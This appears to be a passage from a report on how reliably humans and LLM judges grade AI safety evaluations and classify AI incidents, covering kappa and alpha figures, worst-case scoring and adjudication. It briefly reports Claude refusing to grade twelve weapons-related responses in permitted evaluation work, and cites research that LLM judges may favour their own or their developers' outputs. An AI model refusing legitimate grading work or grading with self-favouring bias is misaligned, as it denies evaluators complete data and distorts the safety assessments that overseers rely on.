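Human raters are too slow to grade the thousands of answers a model gives in testing, so developers often use an LLM judge. The Systemic Risk Index of September 2026 uses two such judges. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four specified risks and tested 18 models on them. They presented each request in five altered forms. Four changed the wording or framing, and the fifth was a longer scenario with invented documents and a working context. A higher score means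 safer behaviour.

Where a benchmark has no fixed answer key, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the responses separately. Two people also graded a sample without seeing the models' scores. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pair of graders, with the number of responses in brackets.

| Specified risk | Both humans | Human and Claude | Human and GPT | Both LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
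| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 0.84 (15) | 1.00 (5) | 0.84 (15) | 0.86 (1,884) |
| Cyber offence | 0.78 (25) | 0.84 (25) | 0.89 (25) | 0.76 (3,000) |
| Loss of control | 1.00 (5) | 1.00 (4) | 1.00 (5) | 0.78 (550) |
| Harmful manipulation | 0.79 (50) | 0.71 (49) | 0.66 (50) | 0.84 (6,605) |
| All | 0.82 (95) | 0.79 (83) | 0.78 (95) | 0.83 (12,039) |

Overall, the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. For individual risks, there are often too few human checks to draw firm conclusions. Two graders who agree 80% of the time would agree on five out of five responses about a third of the time, so the perfect scores for loss of control are weak evidence of high agreement.

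Claude also refused to grade 12 of the sampled responses. The counts in the table imply that ten of these concerned weapons, which left only five weapons responses to compare with human grades. If Claude refused the most dangerous ones, the perfect kappa measures agreement only on the easier responses.

These figures concern the grading of single responses. The Index then converts the grades into ratings from F− to A+, and how it does this can matter more than any disagreement between judges. The average view counts all five altered forms towards a model's score, while the worst-case view counts only the lowest score for each item. The 18 models' scores are 15 to 37 points lower under the worst-case view. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.7 Flash both average about 72, but in the worst case Llama scores 36 and Qwen 49.

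Part of this drop would occur even if rewording had no effect. If a model has a 90% chance of responding safely to each form of a request, independently of the others, its average score is 90%, but it responds safely to all five forms only 59% of the time. The worst-case score is still the better guide to misuse, because an attacker who fails with one wording can try another. It is also more sensitive to grading errors. A judge that wrongly marks 2% of safe responses as unsafe would take 2 points off the average score of a perfectly safe model and almost 10 off its worst-case score.

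Users of the dashboard can also choose how heavily a model's general capability counts against it. With equal weights, the rating is the square root of the safety score × (100 − the capability score). If one model scores 80 for safety and 50 for capability, and another scores 70 and 20, the first looks safer on behaviour alone. But with equal weights, the first is rated 63 and the second 75. Two judges could therefore agree on every response without settling which model poses the greater risk.

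LLM judges agree less when the rules leave more to interpretation. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) used models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to grade 1,200 answers to patients' questions. Each judge decided whether an answer contained any of six kinds of risky language and rated its severity from 0 to 5.

| Kind of risky language | Krippendorff's alpha for severity |
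|---|---|
| Dosages | 0.71 |
| How urgently to seek care | 0.66 |
| Drugs that should not be combined | 0.62 |
| Instructions to start, stop or change a treatment | 0.53 |
| Overconfident claims | 0.31 |
| High-risk medicines | 0.19 |

Doshi explains that the first four kinds have clear cues in the wording, while the last two require clinical judgement. This is probably only part of the reason. The judges had a list of high-risk medicines, and a rule that a claim is overconfident only if the same or a neighbouring sentence contains no approved hedge, such as "may" or "consult". They disagreed mainly about whether such language was present. Even with a list, it seems hard to decide whether an answer advises a patient to use a drug or merely mentions it.

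Only the agreement values for dosages reach 0.67, the minimum Krippendorff requires for even tentative conclusions. These higher values do not show that the judges were right about dosages, because nobody had yet checked the judges against clinicians.

### Incidents and legal classes

Incident records supply the base rates in a risk model, so misclassified incidents can distort its estimates. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) classifies 1,331 AI incidents involving children, with a random sample of 150 classified independently by more than one coder. Agreement was acceptable on the kind of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed and on which cases to flag as worst cases, plausibly because reports usually state the harm, while coders have to infer the failure. Agreement on failures was below an alpha of 0.80, so the paper treats all findings that depend on those classifications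 as provisional, a good practice for providers to copy.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examines unnoticed failures in the measurement of AI systems. Its author and an engineer from Meta sorted 20 incidents into classes and agreed on every one. The paper calls this "strong evidence" that its classes are unambiguous, but 20 agreements in 20 cases are compatible with a true agreement rate of 84%, which would mean a kappa of about 0.80. In at least one borderline case, both raters followed the cause named in the incident's description, which is easier than working out the cause from raw evidence.

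*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports a kappa of 1.0 for one comparison between a language model and a human rater, higher than for any other pair. The paper does not rely on this figure because the human rater may have seen the model's labels.

Other incident collections provide less evidence of agreement. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), with 487 records, reports no agreement statistics, though it flags cases where the AI agent's causal role is debatable. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), a language model classified each incident three times, and the researchers kept categories that appeared at least twice. This removes random slips, but not errors that recur in all three runs because the model consistently misreads a category.

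The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into risk classes, which are separate from systemic risk. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses data that include one of these classes for each incident, along with severity ratings for ten kinds of harm. Because each incident has only one risk class recorded, the data cannot show whether another assessor would have chosen the same class.

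Agreement on risk tiers could be studied in much the same way as agreement on incidents. The AI Office could give several qualified evaluators the same test results and tier definitions, and ask each which tier the model had reached and what margin they had applied. The comparison would need many models, or many invented variations of a few, because a handful of easy cases could produce another perfect kappa.

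### Does agreement make a classification trustworthy?

Suppose two assessors answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both will be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so they will agree in 68%. When they agree, they will be right 94% of the time, which is a good reason to pay for a second assessor.

Now suppose that 10% of the cases contain something that misleads both assessors, such as a report that omits a failed safeguard, and that their errors on the other cases are independent. If each is still right 80% of the time overall, they will agree in 82% of cases, but their shared answers will be right only 86% of the time. They agree more often than they would if all their errors were independent, but their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

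Agreement between assessors counts as evidence only if they did not confer before giving their answers. The coders of the incidents involving children settled all their disagreements in discussion, but the agreement figures describe their classifications before discussion. Discussion can correct mistakes, but if one person gives way each time, the final classifications are just the other person's. A company should therefore keep the original ratings and record who changed them and why. It should also tell the AI Office if one person prevails in most disagreements, for example if the head of a product team prevails in 11 of 12.

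Two judges built on related models may make the same mistakes, and so may judges from different companies. In the Systemic Risk Index, the two judges agreed with each other on manipulation at 0.84, but with people at 0.66 and 0.71. The people agreed with each other at 0.79. This could be because the judges shared a view of manipulation that people do not hold, but with about 50 human-graded responses, it could also be chance.

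Models from OpenAI and Anthropic hold the top five places in the Index under both the average and the worst-case view, and models from the same two companies grade many of the responses. Doshi cites research showing that LLM judges can favour their own outputs. Such bias may have helped the five models, or they may simply be safer. Emmerson and colleagues could test this by checking whether the judges are more lenient than people towards these companies' models in particular. High agreement between the two judges cannot rule out bias, since both might favour polite refusals in a style they share.

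People can share a bias too. All three psychiatrists trained in the United States, so even if they had agreed with each other, psychiatrists elsewhere might have disagreed with them.

Assessors can agree with each other while using a category that fits the risk poorly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that some definitions of an AI incident include harm that could have happened but did not, while others exclude it. Suppose a gang breaks into a hospital's network with a model's help, and staff stop the gang before it locks any records. Two coders using a definition that excludes near misses would agree that no incident had occurred, even though the Code counts a near miss among the possible reasons to reassess a model.

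The Index has a similar weakness. A human rater found that 83% of the altered requests in a sample still tested the original harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation did. If an alteration turns a request for propaganda into a harmless question, two judges may correctly agree that the answer is safe, but the answer won't show how the model handles requests for propaganda. Emmerson and colleagues also assigned the benchmarks to risks themselves, and they acknowledge that other experts might assign them differently.

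**Did the raters see adequate evidence?** In the study of security controls, both assessors could use only files in the projects' public repositories. They had to score a control as 0 if they found no sign of it there, although an organisation might keep the evidence elsewhere. In the published scores, 9 of their 18 exact agreements were shared zeros, so half of the agreement may show only that neither assessor could find a document. Missing information could instead have made the psychiatrists disagree. They knew nothing about the user, so each had to imagine one, and one of them pointed out that colleagues might imagine somebody else.

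A provider that reports high agreement in its Model Report should therefore also report how the raters worked and what they saw. Reuel and colleagues' annotators, for instance, reached alphas of 0.75 and 0.83 when rating how fully developers and outsiders had reported their tests, but they did not rate whether the tests were sound.

### Disagreement as information

Counting each disagreement as an error assumes that a correct rating exists. Jafari and colleagues doubt that there is one for many of the answers in their study, and argue that researchers should report experts' disagreement instead of averaging their ratings. If one psychiatrist gives an answer a 4 for clarity about an AI's limits and another gives it a 2, the average of 3 represents neither psychiatrist's standard. Using the average therefore sets a standard of good care that nobody has openly chosen.

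They are also sceptical of adjudication, in which the raters or a third person settle each difference. Their raters had already practised together, and more discussion might make them conform. Forcing an answer would also require one expert to give up a defensible view of care. They recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, linking each rating to that approach, and sending the most disputed cases to people for closer review.

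The argument against averaging is convincing. The argument against adjudication goes too far, because part of the dispute over an AI's limits came from a vague question. The researchers could have asked separately whether an answer states that it comes from an AI and whether it refers the user to a professional. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed on most of those facts. They might still have disagreed on whether every answer needs such a statement, but that is a policy question, which a company or regulator can decide openly.

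How assessors should respond to a disagreement therefore depends on its cause. Suppose two assessors at the hospital company rate the severity of a week-long outage that delays 400 operations, and one calls it "major" while the other calls it "moderate". If they interpreted "major" differently, the company should define it more precisely, for example by stating how many delayed operations make an outage major.

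Adjudication is appropriate if one assessor overlooked a report that several patients came to serious harm, because both assessors can read the report and correct the rating. When the two assessors in Huang and colleagues' study disagreed, they inspected the same files again and kept the lower score if the evidence was still unclear. The lower score is the cautious choice when rating security controls, whereas the higher class is the cautious choice when rating severity.

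Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist. For example, nobody may know how many patients would be harmed in an attack that has never happened. The company can then commission more research or widen its safety margin. If the assessors agree on the likely effects but differ on how much harm society should accept, more research will not settle the disagreement. The company should report both views, and the person responsible for the decision should explain the choice.

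The same reasoning applies to the risk tier. The company's model scored 30% on the exploit tasks, and the tier begins at 40%. Suppose three assessors independently estimate that the score with better tools would have been 34%, 38% and 43%. If the company used the average, about 38%, it would treat the model as below the tier, but a margin wide enough to cover all three estimates would put the model in the tier.

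If a company always uses the highest estimate, the result depends on how many people it asks. If each assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly placing a model above the tier, the chance of at least one such error is 14% for a panel of three and 64% for a panel of 20. A company could respond by asking fewer people, so it should fix the panel's size and the rule before anyone sees the results. For example, the rule could be that two of five assessors are enough to treat the tier as reached. The Model Report should give all five estimates so that the AI Office can see what a different rule would have decided.
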